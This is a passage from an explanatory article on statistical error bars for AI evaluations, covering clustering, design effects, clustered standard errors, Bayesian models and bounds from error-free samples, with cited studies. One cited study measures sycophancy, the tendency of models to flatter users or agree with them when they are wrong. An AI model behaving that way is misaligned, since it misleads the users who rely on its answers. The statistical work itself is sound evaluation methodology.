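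Each score has variance *p*(1 − *p*), so the separate variances add up to *np*(1 − *p*). Pairs from different clusters add nothing, because she picks the clusters independently. (Strictly, she can't pick the same batch twice, but that hardly matters with four batches out of 200.)

Pairs from the same cluster do add something. Let θ be the error rate of a cluster, and assume that the outputs in it fail independently at that rate. Two of them are both wrong with probability θ², so over all clusters the covariance is E[θ²] − *p*². This is the variance of θ from cluster to cluster, or the between-cluster variance, *B*. In the example it is the 0.0144 calculated earlier. Every output has *m* − 1 partners in its own cluster, so these pairs contribute *n*(*m* − 1)*B* to the variance of the sum. Altogether,

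Var = [*np*(1 − *p*) + *n*(*m* − 1)*B*]/*n*² = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*] × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ], where ρ = *B*/[*p*(1 − *p*)].

The first factor is the binomial variance. The second, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, is the design effect. Here ρ is the intraclass correlation, which measures how strongly two outputs from the same cluster tend to be right or wrong together.

A single score has a variance of 0.0475, of which 0.0144 comes from differences between batches and 0.0331 comes from the mix of right and wrong outputs within batches (the within-cluster variance). So ρ is 0.0144/0.0475, or about 0.30. This matches the 34% chance that a second output from a batch is wrong if the first one was, because 34% is about 30% of the way from the overall error rate of 5% to 100%.

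For four batches of 50, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.303 ≈ 15.9. The standard error is 1.54 × √15.9 ≈ 6.1 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for a simple random sample. The effective sample size is 200/15.9, or about 13, so her 200 outputs give about as precise an estimate of the error rate as 13 outputs drawn individually at random.

With batches this large, even a much smaller ρ, such as 0.02, would give a design effect of 1.98 and nearly double the variance.

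With a standard error of 6.1 points, her interval would extend 12 points either side of her sampled rate. It would contain the true rate in about 95% of draws, which are nearly all the draws with at most one hard batch. But an interval from −11% to 13% describes what she knows poorly, because the bell curve fits badly with so few batches. She would also need to know ρ, and she can't tell from four easy batches that hard ones exist.

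### Kish's formula and unequal clusters

The statistician Leslie Kish coined the term "design effect" in his 1965 book *Survey Sampling*, which gives the formula for clusters and defines the effective sample size. Survey organisations need both because interviewers often visit several households in one neighbourhood to save on travel, and neighbours tend to be alike. Researchers now apply the formula to AI models. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), a test of the cultural values that models express, cites the formula to support analysing the results scenario by scenario, however many answers a model gave to each. It also cites Hurlbert's term "sacrificial pseudoreplication", which means the mistake of pooling repeated measurements of one unit as if they were independent.

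Their version of the formula uses the average cluster size as *m*. When clusters differ in size, this makes the design effect too small, because the number of pairs in a cluster grows roughly with the square of its size. Counting the pairs again shows that *m* should be the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by *n*. If the reviewer's four batches held 110, 30, 30 and 30 outputs, the average size would still be 50, but the corrected *m* would be (110² + 3 × 30²)/200 = 74. The design effect would be about 23 instead of 16, and the effective sample size would fall from 13 to 9. This correction assumes that large batches are no more likely to be hard than small ones.

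### More checks in the same four batches

Checking more outputs from the same batches soon stops helping. The effective sample size is

*n*/[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ] = *km*/[*m*ρ + (1 − ρ)].

The denominator is never less than *m*ρ, so the effective sample size cannot exceed *k*/ρ. With four batches and ρ = 0.303, that limit is 13.2.

If the reviewer checks one output in each of the four batches, her effective sample size is 4. With ten in each it is 10.7, and with all 50 it is 12.6. Going from 40 checks to 200 therefore adds about as much precision as two independently drawn outputs. With only four batches, her effective sample size could not exceed 13.2, even if each batch held a million outputs and she checked them all.

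This limit comes from the between-cluster part of the variance, *B*/*k*. Checking more outputs within a batch improves her estimate of that batch's error rate but doesn't change which batches she picked, so only picking more batches can reduce *B*/*k*. The limit assumes that she picked a small fraction of the batches she wants to describe.

### Why outputs drawn one by one escape

A simple random sample of 200 outputs also contains some pairs from the same batch, about 98 out of 19,900. The binomial formula can ignore these pairs, even though their outputs are as alike as any other two from one batch.

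Clustering doesn't make the sampled error rate less certain if a reviewer draws a simple random sample from all the outputs. Two outputs from the same batch are more alike than two picked without regard to batch, but two from different batches are slightly less alike. Over all the pairs she might draw, these effects cancel, except for a tiny negative covariance that arises because she can't draw the same output twice.

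In a simple random sample, the chance of drawing, say, ten wrong outputs depends only on how many of the 10,000 are wrong, not on where they are in the log. If the 500 errors filled ten whole batches and the other batches had none, the standard error of a simple random sample would still be 1.5 points. The standard error from four whole batches would rise to about 11 points, because each batch would then count as a single observation.

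Clustering therefore increases the variance of a sampled error rate for last month only if errors are correlated within clusters *and* the reviewer draws more than one output from a cluster at a time. If ρ is 0 or *m* is 1, the design effect is 1.

### Future work

Even after the reviewer has correctly checked all 10,000 outputs, what she knows about future work depends on the inputs to come.

If the same 20 types keep arriving in the same proportions, her error rate from 10,000 outputs has a standard error of only √(0.0331/10,000), or about 0.2 percentage points. This uncertainty arises because the model may fail on different outputs next time.

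Now suppose last month's types were a random sample from a very large set of possible types, a tenth of which are hard. The types are now clusters, with *k* = 20 and *m* = 500. The design effect is about 152, and the standard error is 2.7 points even though she has checked everything. Nearly all of that standard error comes from *B*/*k*, since √(0.0144/20) ≈ 0.027. Her 10,000 checks estimate the long-run error rate about as precisely as 66 independent checks would.

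These 2.7 points reflect chance variation in which types turned up. If every month brought 20 fresh types, about one month in eight would contain no hard ones. A reviewer who checked every output in such a month would correctly find that month's error rate to be about 1%. Predicting the rate in a particular later month is harder than estimating the long-run rate, because the later month's mix of types also varies by chance. The difference in error rate between two months with fresh types has a standard deviation of 3.8 points.

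NIST's "generalized accuracy" is a target of this kind, with benchmark questions in place of last month's types. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), the full report behind the NIST summary, uses a statistical model to split the variance in test results into its sources and estimate how difficult each question is.

The problem is older than AI. Writing about factory goods, the statistician W. Edwards Deming (1941) pointed out that even a 100 percent sample of last month's production is only a sample of what the same machines would have produced under the same conditions. His *On Probability As a Basis For Action* (1975) separates "enumerative" studies, which lead to action on the material at hand, from "analytic" studies, which lead to action on the process that produced it. Testing a shipload of ore to decide what to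 pay for it is an enumerative problem, while comparing varieties of wheat for next year's planting is an analytic one. Deming's test is whether a complete check would settle the question, as it would for the ore but not for the wheat.

Deming would not have accepted 2.7 points as the full uncertainty about future work. He argued that no statistical method can extrapolate to conditions outside those studied, and that in an analytic problem nobody can calculate the risk of a wrong decision. An airline wrote to him that nine of its aircraft would have completed 1,250 hours of testing "under all conditions" before entering service. He asked how past tests could cover all future conditions. From then on he made the experts he worked with state in advance the range of stress they would test, and told them the results would hold only within that range.

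His objection applies to the example too. The figure of 2.7 points depends on future types of input resembling a random draw from the stock that supplied last month's. A new customer or a new version of the model could change that, and no formula would show how far off the figure would then be. The reviewer can still follow Deming's practice and list the types of input her figure covers.

### Is correlation a reason to adjust?

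Outputs in a log can be alike in many ways at once, such as type, hour, customer or length. A reviewer who adjusted her error bars for every similarity would not know where to stop. Abadie and colleagues start with the same puzzle in economics. They ask why researchers adjust for the state people live in but not for their gender, if similar outcomes within groups are reason enough to adjust.

Abadie and colleagues answer this in the final version of their paper, published in 2023, by describing sampling in two stages. Each cluster enters the sample with probability *q*, and then each unit in the chosen clusters enters with a second probability. If *q* is 1, every cluster is included and the result is a random sample of units. An average from it needs no adjustment, however alike the units in a cluster are. If *q* is close to 0, the sample contains a few clusters out of many and the full adjustment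 is right. For values in between, the full adjustment is too large.

When the reviewer picks four of 200 batches, *q* is 0.02, and allowing for that lowers her standard error only from 6.14 to 6.09 points. If she checked 100 whole batches, *q* would be 0.5, and the design effect formula would give a standard error of 1.2 points when the correct figure is 0.9. If she checked all 200, the correct standard error would be zero.

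The table applies this rule to the example. For future work, the clusters are types, and *q* is close to 0 because last month's work included only 20 of a very large number of types.

| Outputs checked | Target | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200, one by one | Last month | 1 | 200 | 1.5 |
| Four whole batches | Last month | 15.9 | 13 | 6.1 |
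| 200, one by one | Future work, new types | 4.0 | 50 | 3.1 |
| All 10,000 | Future work, new types | 152 | 66 | 2.7 |

The error rate from the same 200 outputs, drawn one by one, has a standard error of 1.5 points for last month and 3.1 points for future work. The larger figure includes chance variation both in which outputs were drawn and in which 20 types turned up. Both figures are correct, and the reviewer can't choose between them by studying her scores. Abadie and colleagues point out that the sample holds no information about *q*, so she has to get it from outside the sample.

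Abadie and colleagues argue that unnecessary adjustment for clustering does harm, as it did in their simulation. Some researchers treat the larger standard error as the safe choice, and the paper quotes a survey that recommends large clusters out of caution. If the reviewer wanted only last month's rate but adjusted for types anyway, she would conclude that no number of checks could bring her standard error below 2.7 points, even though checking the whole log would bring it to zero.

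The opposite mistake, leaving out an adjustment that is needed, is easier to make. Suppose a colleague exports four batches from the log and the reviewer draws 100 outputs at random from the file. She may think she has a simple random sample and use the binomial formula, which gives a standard error of 2.2 points. The standard error for the whole month is about 6.3 points, because the colleague had already picked the clusters. If the model had produced only those four batches all month, the file would look the same, but no adjustment would be needed.

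She also has to adjust for the right kind of cluster. Suppose she checks all 10,000 outputs to estimate the rate on future work, but clusters them by batch instead of by type. Her standard error is then 0.9 points, a third of the correct figure, because the formula counts ten batches of one type as ten separate pieces of evidence.

Economists who hold what Abadie and colleagues call the model-based view would adjust for clustering even when the sample is completely random. They treat the effect of each state as random, taking a new value each time the study is repeated. In the reviewer's case, this means drawing a new set of types each time, which gives the standard error for future work. Much of the disagreement therefore disappears once she states her target. Abadie and colleagues object that the model-based approach requires researchers to assume a structure for these random effects. That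 is a good reason to avoid it when the target is last month's error rate. But anyone who wants to rely on the model next year has to assume something about new inputs, and it is better to state that assumption than to report 1.5 points as if the figure covered those inputs.

### Comparing two prompts

Clustering can also matter when the reviewer has checked all of last month's outputs and cares only about that month, if she wants to compare two ways of running the model. Abadie and colleagues show that whether clustering matters depends on how people assign the treatments they are comparing, as well as on how they draw the sample.

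They illustrate this with census data on 2.6 million people in 52 clusters (the US states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico). In a simple comparison of earnings between people who had and had not attended college, the standard error was 0.0012 without an adjustment for clusters and 0.0269 with the usual adjustment. Their own method gave 0.0035. The usual adjustment was much too large because the data included every state, but some adjustment was needed because college attendance varied from state to state.

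For the reviewer, the treatments might be an old prompt and a new one. Suppose the company randomly assigns 100 batches to each prompt, and she checks all 10,000 outputs. Even if the prompts are equally good, one may appear better because it got fewer hard batches by chance. The standard error of the difference between the two error rates is 1.7 points, while the binomial formula gives 0.4 points. The binomial formula would have been correct if the company had randomly assigned a prompt to each output separately.

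## How strongly do errors cluster in practice, and how do error bars take account of it?

The calculations so far used ρ = 0.30, calculated from the true error rate of every input type. In practice, a reviewer has only the outputs she checked, and she can use them to estimate ρ or to build an interval without calculating it. Either way, the result depends heavily on how many clusters she checked.

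### Estimating ρ from a table of results

Suppose she picks ten batches at random, checks ten outputs in each and gets these results.

| Batch | Outputs checked | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| Second | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Each of the other eight | 10 | 0 | 0% |
| All ten | 100 | 5 | 5% |

The batch rates would differ somewhat even if every output were equally likely to fail, because ten outputs are too few to estimate a rate precisely. She therefore has to subtract the variation that chance alone would produce.

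1. The ten batch rates average 0.05. Their variance is (0.35² + 9 × 0.05²)/9 = 0.0161.
2. In a batch with error rate *r*, the variance of single scores is *r*(1 − *r*). She multiplies this by 10/9 because she measured *r* on the same ten outputs. The result is 0.267 for the first batch, 0.1 for the second and 0 for the rest, an average of 0.0367. This is the within-cluster variance.
3. A batch rate is an average of ten scores, so luck contributes a tenth of 0.0367, or 0.0037, to the variance in step 1. The remaining 0.0124 is her estimate of the between-cluster variance.
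4. Her estimate of ρ is 0.0124/(0.0124 + 0.0367), or about 0.25.

That is close to the true 0.30, but only by luck. If the first batch had contained two wrong outputs instead of four, the same steps would have given 0.06. In about a third of draws, her ten batches would include no hard one. She might then find a single wrong output among the 100, and her estimate of ρ would be exactly zero. Two wrong outputs in different batches would make the estimate slightly negative, which usually means only that the data show no clustering.

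### Adding up each cluster's surplus

Miller recommends a standard error that accounts for clustering without a separate estimate of ρ. It starts from the ordinary squared standard error and, for every pair of scores from the same cluster, adds the product of the two scores' differences from the overall average. If outputs from the same batch are wrong together more often than they would be if their errors were independent, these products are positive on balance and the standard error grows.

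There is a quicker way to do the same sum. For each cluster, add up the distances of its scores from the overall average, then square the total. Squaring a sum produces every pair's product automatically, so

SE² = (1/*n*²) × Σ (cluster total)²,

apart from a negligible difference in how the ordinary variance is calculated.

At an overall rate of 5%, each batch of ten would average 0.5 errors. The first batch has 3.5 more than that, the second has 0.5 more, and the other eight each have 0.5 fewer. The squares of these differences add up to 14.5, so the standard error is √14.5/100, or 3.8 percentage points, compared with 2.2 from the binomial formula.

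The method assumes that clusters are independent of each other, but it allows any pattern of correlation within them and works for clusters of different sizes. Miller describes it as a sliding scale: if scores within clusters are uncorrelated, the result is the ordinary standard error, and if they are identical, each cluster counts as one observation.

The formula also works for comparing two models or prompts on the same inputs. The reviewer replaces each score with the difference between the two scores on that input and applies the formula to the differences. This removes any difficulty that affects both equally.

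Miller's 2024 paper reported both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three published tests. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage of text. MGSM asks the same maths problems in many languages, so each cluster consists of the translations of one problem.

| Test | Ordinary standard error (points) | Clustered standard error (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
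| MGSM | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

Squaring the ratios gives the design effects, from which ρ can be roughly estimated. MGSM has ten versions of each problem and a design effect of about 3.5, so ρ is about 0.3. RACE-H has only three or four questions per passage, and its ρ is about 0.1. For DROP, with about 16 questions per passage, the same calculation gives about 0.5, which is probably too high because some passages have many more questions than others. Although DROP and RACE-H are both reading tests clustered by passage, ignoring the clusters matters a great deal for DROP and hardly at all for RACE-H. Miller concluded that Meta's published intervals for its Llama 3 models on reading tests were probably too narrow.

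### Resampling whole clusters

The bootstrap replaces the formula with simulation. It treats the sample as a stand-in for the population and draws new samples from it to see how much the result varies. The reviewer draws one of her ten batches at random, notes all ten of its results and puts it back. After ten draws she has a new sample of 100 results, in which some batches appear twice or more and others are missing. She calculates its error rate, repeats the procedure thousands of times, and takes the range of the middle 95% of these rates as her interval.

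For her table, the interval runs from 0% to about 13%. Drawing the 100 outputs one by one would have given a narrower interval, from 1% to 10%, because that breaks up the batches and loses the correlation within them.

The software library *evalci* has a function that resamples whole clusters in this way. METR resamples whole families of related tasks when it estimates how long a task a model can complete. In *Who Gets Named*, Żatuchin (2026) studied how AI models recommend estate agents, car sellers and insurance brokers, and whether answers that name a person cite different kinds of website from answers that don't. He resampled all the answers to a prompt together. Resampling single answers would have made his intervals about a third too narrow.

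Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average, since the formula does the same job. The bootstrap is more useful for results without a convenient formula, such as a median. But it can only draw on the clusters in the sample, so if none of the reviewer's ten batches is of a hard type, no resample will contain one.

### Modelling the clusters

A hierarchical Bayesian model can allow for clusters that the sample missed because it assumes a distribution of error rates across clusters. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) uses a beta-binomial model for right-or-wrong scores. Each cluster has its own error rate, drawn from a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1. Its two parameters are the overall error rate, which the reviewer wants to know, and a concentration *d*, which is larger when clusters have more similar rates. The intraclass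 correlation is ρ = 1/(1 + *d*).

The calculation starts with a prior, which states how plausible each pair of values is before anyone sees the data. Bowyer and colleagues treat every overall rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible and give *d* an exponential distribution with an average of 1. Their program then takes four steps:

1. It draws thousands of pairs of values from the prior.
2. For each pair, it calculates the probability of the observed error counts.
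3. It draws again from these pairs, choosing each in proportion to that probability.
4. It reports the middle 95% of the overall rates in this second draw.

If the model and prior are right, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying in the interval. For the reviewer's table, the interval is about 2% to 27%.

| Method | 95% interval for the ten batches |
|---|---|
| Binomial formula | 0.7% to 9.3% |
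| Clustered standard error | −2.5% to 12.5% |
| Cluster bootstrap | 0% to 13% |
| Beta-binomial model, priors as in Bowyer and colleagues | 2% to 27% |

The last interval extends so much higher partly because ten batches can't rule out many hard batches elsewhere, and partly because of the priors. Under a flat prior, an error rate of 60% is as plausible as one of 5%. The prior on *d* also favors strong clustering, with a 50% chance that ρ is above 0.59 and a 90% chance that it is above 0.3. A reviewer with good reason to expect a low error rate or weak clustering could choose a different prior and get a narrower interval, but she should say which prior she used. With hundreds of clusters, the choice would matter much less.

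Bowyer and colleagues tested these methods on simulated data. They drew 100 values of a model's true performance and, for each value, generated 200 data sets at each of four sizes, from three to 100 questions. They then counted how often each method's interval contained the true value. On small data sets, intervals based on the ordinary and clustered standard errors both fell short of their stated coverage. Of the methods they compared, only the Bayesian model with clusters reached it across the different sizes.

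That model had an advantage because the simulated data came from the same beta-binomial model and priors it assumed. Error rates in real clusters need not follow a beta distribution, and in the invented example they don't, since each cluster's rate is either 1% or 41%. Bowyer and colleagues also ran simulations in which the prior didn't match the data. The Bayesian intervals generally covered the true value at least as often as intervals from the standard-error methods, and often did better. This supports using the model on small samples, but it doesn't guarantee 95% coverage for a particular company's log.

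Other researchers, such as Keller and colleagues in their NIST report, use related models for larger problems. HiBayES, a 2025 software package, fits hierarchical Bayesian models to AI test results.

### Why few clusters make the standard error too small

Economists often treat about 50 clusters as the minimum for a clustered standard error. With fewer clusters, the standard error tends to be too small.

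The first is easy to correct. The formula measures each cluster's surplus from the sample average, which includes those same clusters, so it understates the surpluses. The clustered standard error is also an estimate, and with few clusters it can be far off. Software often multiplies the squared standard error by *k*/(*k* − 1), where *k* is the number of clusters. It also replaces 1.96 with a larger multiplier from Student's *t*-distribution, which is 2.26 for ten clusters and 2.01 for 50. For the reviewer's table, these corrections widen the interval from 7.5 to 9.1 points either side of 5%.

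The second reason is that the sample may contain no hard batches. If the reviewer draws none and finds one wrong output, her estimated error rate is 1% and her clustered standard error is about one percentage point. Even with both corrections, the interval ends at 3.3%, below the true 5%. Across all possible samples of ten batches with ten outputs checked in each, the uncorrected 95% interval contains the true rate only about two thirds of the time.

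With 50 random batches, she would miss all the hard ones in fewer than 1% of draws, because a tenth of the batches are hard. If only one batch in 100 were hard, she would miss them all about 60% of the time. The risk depends on how many bad clusters she can expect to draw, and the total number of clusters in the sample is only a rough guide to that.

### Three studies that measured ρ

Three papers from 2026 report values of ρ for tests of language models.

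*DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) presents a multiple-choice test about repairing industrial equipment. A program expanded 118 expert rules, such as what to inspect when a temperature stays too high, into thousands of questions. The analysis of clustering covers the 5,180 questions that ask for the most relevant action, and treats the questions from each rule, about 44 on average, as one cluster.

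In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) studied sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong. He gave 350 prompts to eight variants of Google's Gemini models under three sets of instructions, and an AI judge scored each response from 1 to 5.

Żatuchin asked four models 120 questions a buyer might type, five times each, and recorded whether each answer named an individual professional. In both Keough's and Żatuchin's studies, a cluster is all the responses to one prompt.

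| Study | Responses | ρ | Effective sample size | Models combined in one ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Silva and colleagues | 5,180 | 0.90 | About 130 | One |
| Keough | 8,830 | 0.171 | 1,716 | Eight variants |
| Żatuchin | 2,400 | 0.258 | 407 | Four |

These losses are large enough to change conclusions. Żatuchin compared nine English prompts with exact translations into the local language. The models named a person in 36.7% of answers to the English prompts and 15.6% to the translations. A test that treated all 360 answers as independent gave a *p*-value of 0.000007, meaning that a gap this large would almost never arise by chance. Allowing for clustering raised the *p*-value to 0.074, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

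Keough did not account for clustering in his published intervals, which he estimates are about 2.3 times too narrow. His main comparison was among three generations of Gemini, and when he compared them prompt by prompt, the difference was still far too large to be due to chance.

Combining several models changes what ρ measures. In Żatuchin's data, each answer shares its prompt with 19 others, 15 of them from different models. His 0.258 therefore mostly reflects how far different models agree on which prompts call for a name, and it could be higher or lower for one model alone. Keough's figure also mixes models, and it combines three sets of instructions. The average score fell from 2.21 with no added instruction to 1.16 with a short one. Neither figure shows how strongly one model's outputs would cluster in ordinary use. The outcomes aren't error rates either, since a model that names an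 estate agent hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

### Is 0.90 plausible?

De Silva and colleagues calculated ρ separately for each of 30 models, so their study is the closest of the three to the reviewer's problem. They found values from 0.87 to 0.91. For a model with 75% accuracy, correlation this high widens the interval from ±1.2 to ±7.5 points.

But a ρ of 0.90 doesn't fit their other results. It would mean a model gets nearly all the questions from a given rule right or nearly all of them wrong. At 75% accuracy, the standard deviation of accuracy from rule to rule would have to be about 41 points. They report an average of 22 points, and a model scored 0% or 100% on only 7.3% of rules. Subtracting the variation due to chance from that spread, as in the reviewer's table, gives a ρ of roughly 0.2.

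Their own intervals give the same figure. When they treated each rule as one observation, the intervals were on average 3.2 times as wide as the ordinary ones (±4.1 points instead of ±1.3). That implies a design effect of about 10, a ρ of about 0.2 and an effective sample size of about 500.

The 0.90 figure probably describes average scores on a rule rather than single answers. Averaging over 44 questions removes most of the chance variation, so most of the variation between these averages reflects real differences between rules. Dividing the variance of the rule averages by the sum of that variance and the chance variance left in an average gives about 0.91, close to the reported values. The design effect formula uses the correlation between single answers, so an error bar of ±7.5 points is probably too wide, and about ±4 is more believable.

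Clustering still matters a great deal at 0.2. De Silva and colleagues compared the two best models rule by rule and got a *p*-value of 0.51, against 0.15 when they treated every question as independent. In the rule-by-rule comparisons, no difference between the closest leading models was statistically significant.

### Why a published ρ may not apply to another log

ρ depends on the model, the mix of inputs and how they are grouped. In the invented example, suppose a better prompt cut the failure rate on the hard types from 41% to 11%. The same types would still be the hardest, but ρ would fall from 0.30 to 0.05. If the model and prompt stayed the same but the hard types shrank from a tenth of the work to a hundredth, ρ would fall to 0.11. If the reviewer grouped outputs by something unrelated to difficulty, such as the last digit of an invoice number, ρ would be about zero.

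Żatuchin's results show how much the mix of inputs can matter in real data. The design effect was 2.3 for prompts about Poland and 8.9 for prompts about the Baltic states, though the models, outcome and grouping were the same. With 20 answers per prompt, these correspond to ρ of about 0.07 and 0.41. Using the overall figure of 0.258 for both would have made the error bars too wide for Poland and too narrow for the Baltic states.

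The average ρ from the three papers would also be a poor guide to its typical value. Researchers are more likely to calculate ρ when they suspect that their data are clustered. The designs of these three studies also created clusters, since each study asked many questions about one rule or collected many answers to one prompt. Keough's prompts were meant to provoke sycophancy, and another language model wrote most of them from a small set of samples. None of the papers used logs of ordinary work, where clusters might be customers, documents or days, and where ρ could be much lower or higher. The papers show that ρ is sometimes large enough to matter, but a reviewer has to estimate its size from her own outputs.

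## What does a sample with no errors show?

If the reviewer finds no errors in 200 outputs, her sampled error rate is 0% and the binomial formula gives a standard error of zero. The clustered standard error is also zero, and so is the bootstrap standard error, because there are only correct outputs to resample. Yet the model may still make errors in outputs she didn't review. A more useful calculation finds how high the model's error rate could be before a sample with no errors (a clean sample) would be unlikely.

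### The rule of three

If the true error rate is *p* and the checks are independent, the chance that *n* outputs in a row are all correct is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance falls as *p* rises. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which it reaches 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For 200 outputs the exact bound is 1.49%, and the shortcut gives 1.5%.

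James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" in a 1983 medical paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* According to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026), they answered that seeing no events does not justify concluding that the risk is zero. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues repeated the point in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), for surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications. They recommended the rule for more than 30 patients. For 30 patients, the rule gives an upper bound of 10%, and the exact bound is 9.5%.

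The true rate could be far lower than this 95% upper bound, so the bound is not an estimate of it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that using such a bound to be cautious can backfire in later calculations. For example, if the reviewer multiplied 1.5% by 10,000, she might set aside time to correct 150 errors that don't exist. The paper recommends a Bayesian analysis that uses what is already known about the rate.

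### Four clean batches

In the invented example the true error rate is 5%, so a reviewer who draws 200 outputs one by one would almost never see a sample with no errors. The probability is 0.95^200, or about 0.0035%.

If she checks four whole batches instead, she avoids the hard types about 65% of the time. An easy batch of 50 has no errors with probability 0.99^50, or about 61%, so four easy batches are all clean about 13% of the time. Overall, she draws a clean sample about 9% of the time. By the rule of three, she would then conclude that the error rate is below 1.5%, which is less than a third of the true rate.

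The beta-binomial model can replace the rule of three here. With an overall error rate *p* and concentration *d*, the first output she checks in a batch is wrong with probability *p*. After *j* correct outputs from the same batch, the chance that the next is wrong falls to

*p* × *d*/(*d* + *j*).

With ρ = 1/(1 + *d*) fixed at 0.3, *d* is about 2.33. The chance of an error falls to 0.70*p* after one correct output, 0.19*p* after ten and 0.05*p* after 49. The chance that all *m* outputs in a batch are correct is therefore the product

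[1 − *p*] × [1 − *pd*/(*d* + 1)] × … × [1 − *pd*/(*d* + *m* − 1)].

For four batches, she raises this product to the fourth power. With *m* = 50, the result is 5% when *p* is about 9.5%. Her four clean batches therefore give an upper bound of roughly 10% on the error rate, compared with 1.5% if the outputs had been drawn one by one.

A shortcut gives nearly the same answer. Adding up *d*/(*d* + *j*) for all 50 outputs gives 7.8, so one clean batch is worth about 7.8 independent clean checks. Four clean batches are worth about 31 checks, which gives 3/31, or 9.7%.

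Plant scientists worked on this problem in the 1990s because they inspect leaves or vines in groups and disease spreads in patches. Madden and colleagues (1996), in *Plant-Disease Incidence*, derived confidence intervals for samples in which every plant is healthy. Their equations use the number of groups, the size of each group and ρ.

### Where does ρ come from?

The bound depends heavily on ρ, as these results for four clean batches of 50 show.

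| ρ | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% |
| 0.02 | 2.1% |
| 0.1 | 4.3% |
| 0.3 | 9.5% |
| 0.5 | 16% |
| 1 | 53% |

The reviewer can't tell from a clean sample which row applies, because the sample shows no variation either between batches or within them. Official statisticians face the same difficulty. Parker, Talih and Malec (2017), in *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*, note that the effective sample size is undefined when a survey records no events. Their rule for US health surveys is to use the actual sample size and flag the result for an official to review. For the four batches, that would give an interval from 0% to 1.8%. The upper end is above 1.5% because their interval is two-sided. The interval ignores the clusters, so the official would have to notice them during the review.

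The reviewer could estimate ρ from earlier months in which she found errors, if the model, prompt and mix of inputs have stayed much the same. If she has no such record, she can report the bound for several values of ρ.

She can also find a bound without knowing ρ. A batch is clean with probability at most 1 − *p*, the probability that its first output is correct, so four batches are all clean with probability at most (1 − *p*)⁴. This limit is 5% when *p* is 53%, the figure in the last row. The bound is valid however the errors cluster, but with four batches it is too high to be much use.

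A sample with no errors is more informative when it contains more clusters. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) tested an AI evaluation procedure on cases with no real signal to find. The procedure wrongly accepted none of 20 components, which gives an upper bound of 13.9% on its false acceptance rate. Splitting the components by operating conditions gave 54 smaller units, again with no false acceptances, and lowered the bound to 5.4%. The paper bases its safety claim on the 20 components and treats the lower figure as only descriptive. It also states that the result doesn't mean the procedure has no false positives.

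### Why the effective sample size is only an approximation

Putting the effective sample size into the exact formula can give too high a bound. With ρ = 0.3, four batches of 50 have an effective sample size of 12.7, so the formula gives 1 − 0.05^(1/12.7), or about 21%. This is more than twice the beta-binomial bound of 9.5%.

The two differ because the design effect describes the variance of a sampled error rate, while the bound depends on the chance of finding no errors at all. Two patterns of clustering can produce the same variance but very different chances of finding no errors. Madden and Hughes (1999) calculated how many independent checks would give the same chance of finding no disease as a clustered sample under the beta-binomial model. The number was generally between the effective and actual sample sizes. For the reviewer's four batches, it is about 30, while the effective sample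 size is 12.7 and the actual size is 200.

Survey statisticians use effective sample sizes in exact intervals, and the CDC, the US public health agency, describes the method as generally conservative. The 21% is conservative if error rates follow a beta distribution, but they may not. Suppose that 47% of batches never contain an error and outputs in the other 53% fail 48% of the time. The overall error rate is 25% and ρ is again 0.3, but a sample of four random batches would contain no errors 5% of the time. Both 9.5% and 21% would then be too low.

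In the invented example, the beta-binomial model errs in the other direction. With an error rate of 5% and ρ of 0.3, it gives a 21% chance of four clean batches, when the real chance is 9%. The 9.5% figure therefore depends on a particular assumption about how error rates vary between batches.

### How many clean checks are enough?

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the rule of three to safety tests, in which testers try to provoke harmful outputs with hostile prompts. Kaur treats harmful outputs as the errors and calculates how many prompts a test needs for a result with no harmful outputs to support a given claim.

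One standard is the rule of three in reverse: if the model produced harmful outputs at rate *p*, the test should come out clean less than 5% of the time. Kaur's other standards ask how far a clean result should shift someone's beliefs. They compare two hypotheses, that the rate is *p* and that it is only half of *p*. A clean result is more likely under the lower rate, by a factor of

[(1 − *p*/2)/(1 − *p*)]^*n*,

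and the odds in favour of the lower rate should rise by the same factor.

| What a clean result should do | Checks if *p* is 1% | If *p* is 0.1% | If *p* is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the odds of the lower rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Occur less than 5% of the time at rate *p* | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Multiply the odds by 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Multiply the odds by 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

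Kaur compares eight published sets of test prompts and questions with these standards. The largest has 2,100 items. Seven are large enough to meet the 5% standard at a harm rate of 1%, but none is large enough at 0.1%. AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 prompts, would produce no harmful outputs 59% of the time if the model's harm rate were 0.1%.

The paper is a preprint by a single author, and its harm rates are assumptions based on published estimates, which Kaur calls "defensible rather than authoritative". The sample sizes in the table are simple arithmetic and hold for whatever rate the reader chooses. Whether an existing test is large enough depends on which column describes the real harm, and nobody has good measurements for rare harms. A test with no errors is also weak evidence about ordinary use if its prompts differ from what users send.

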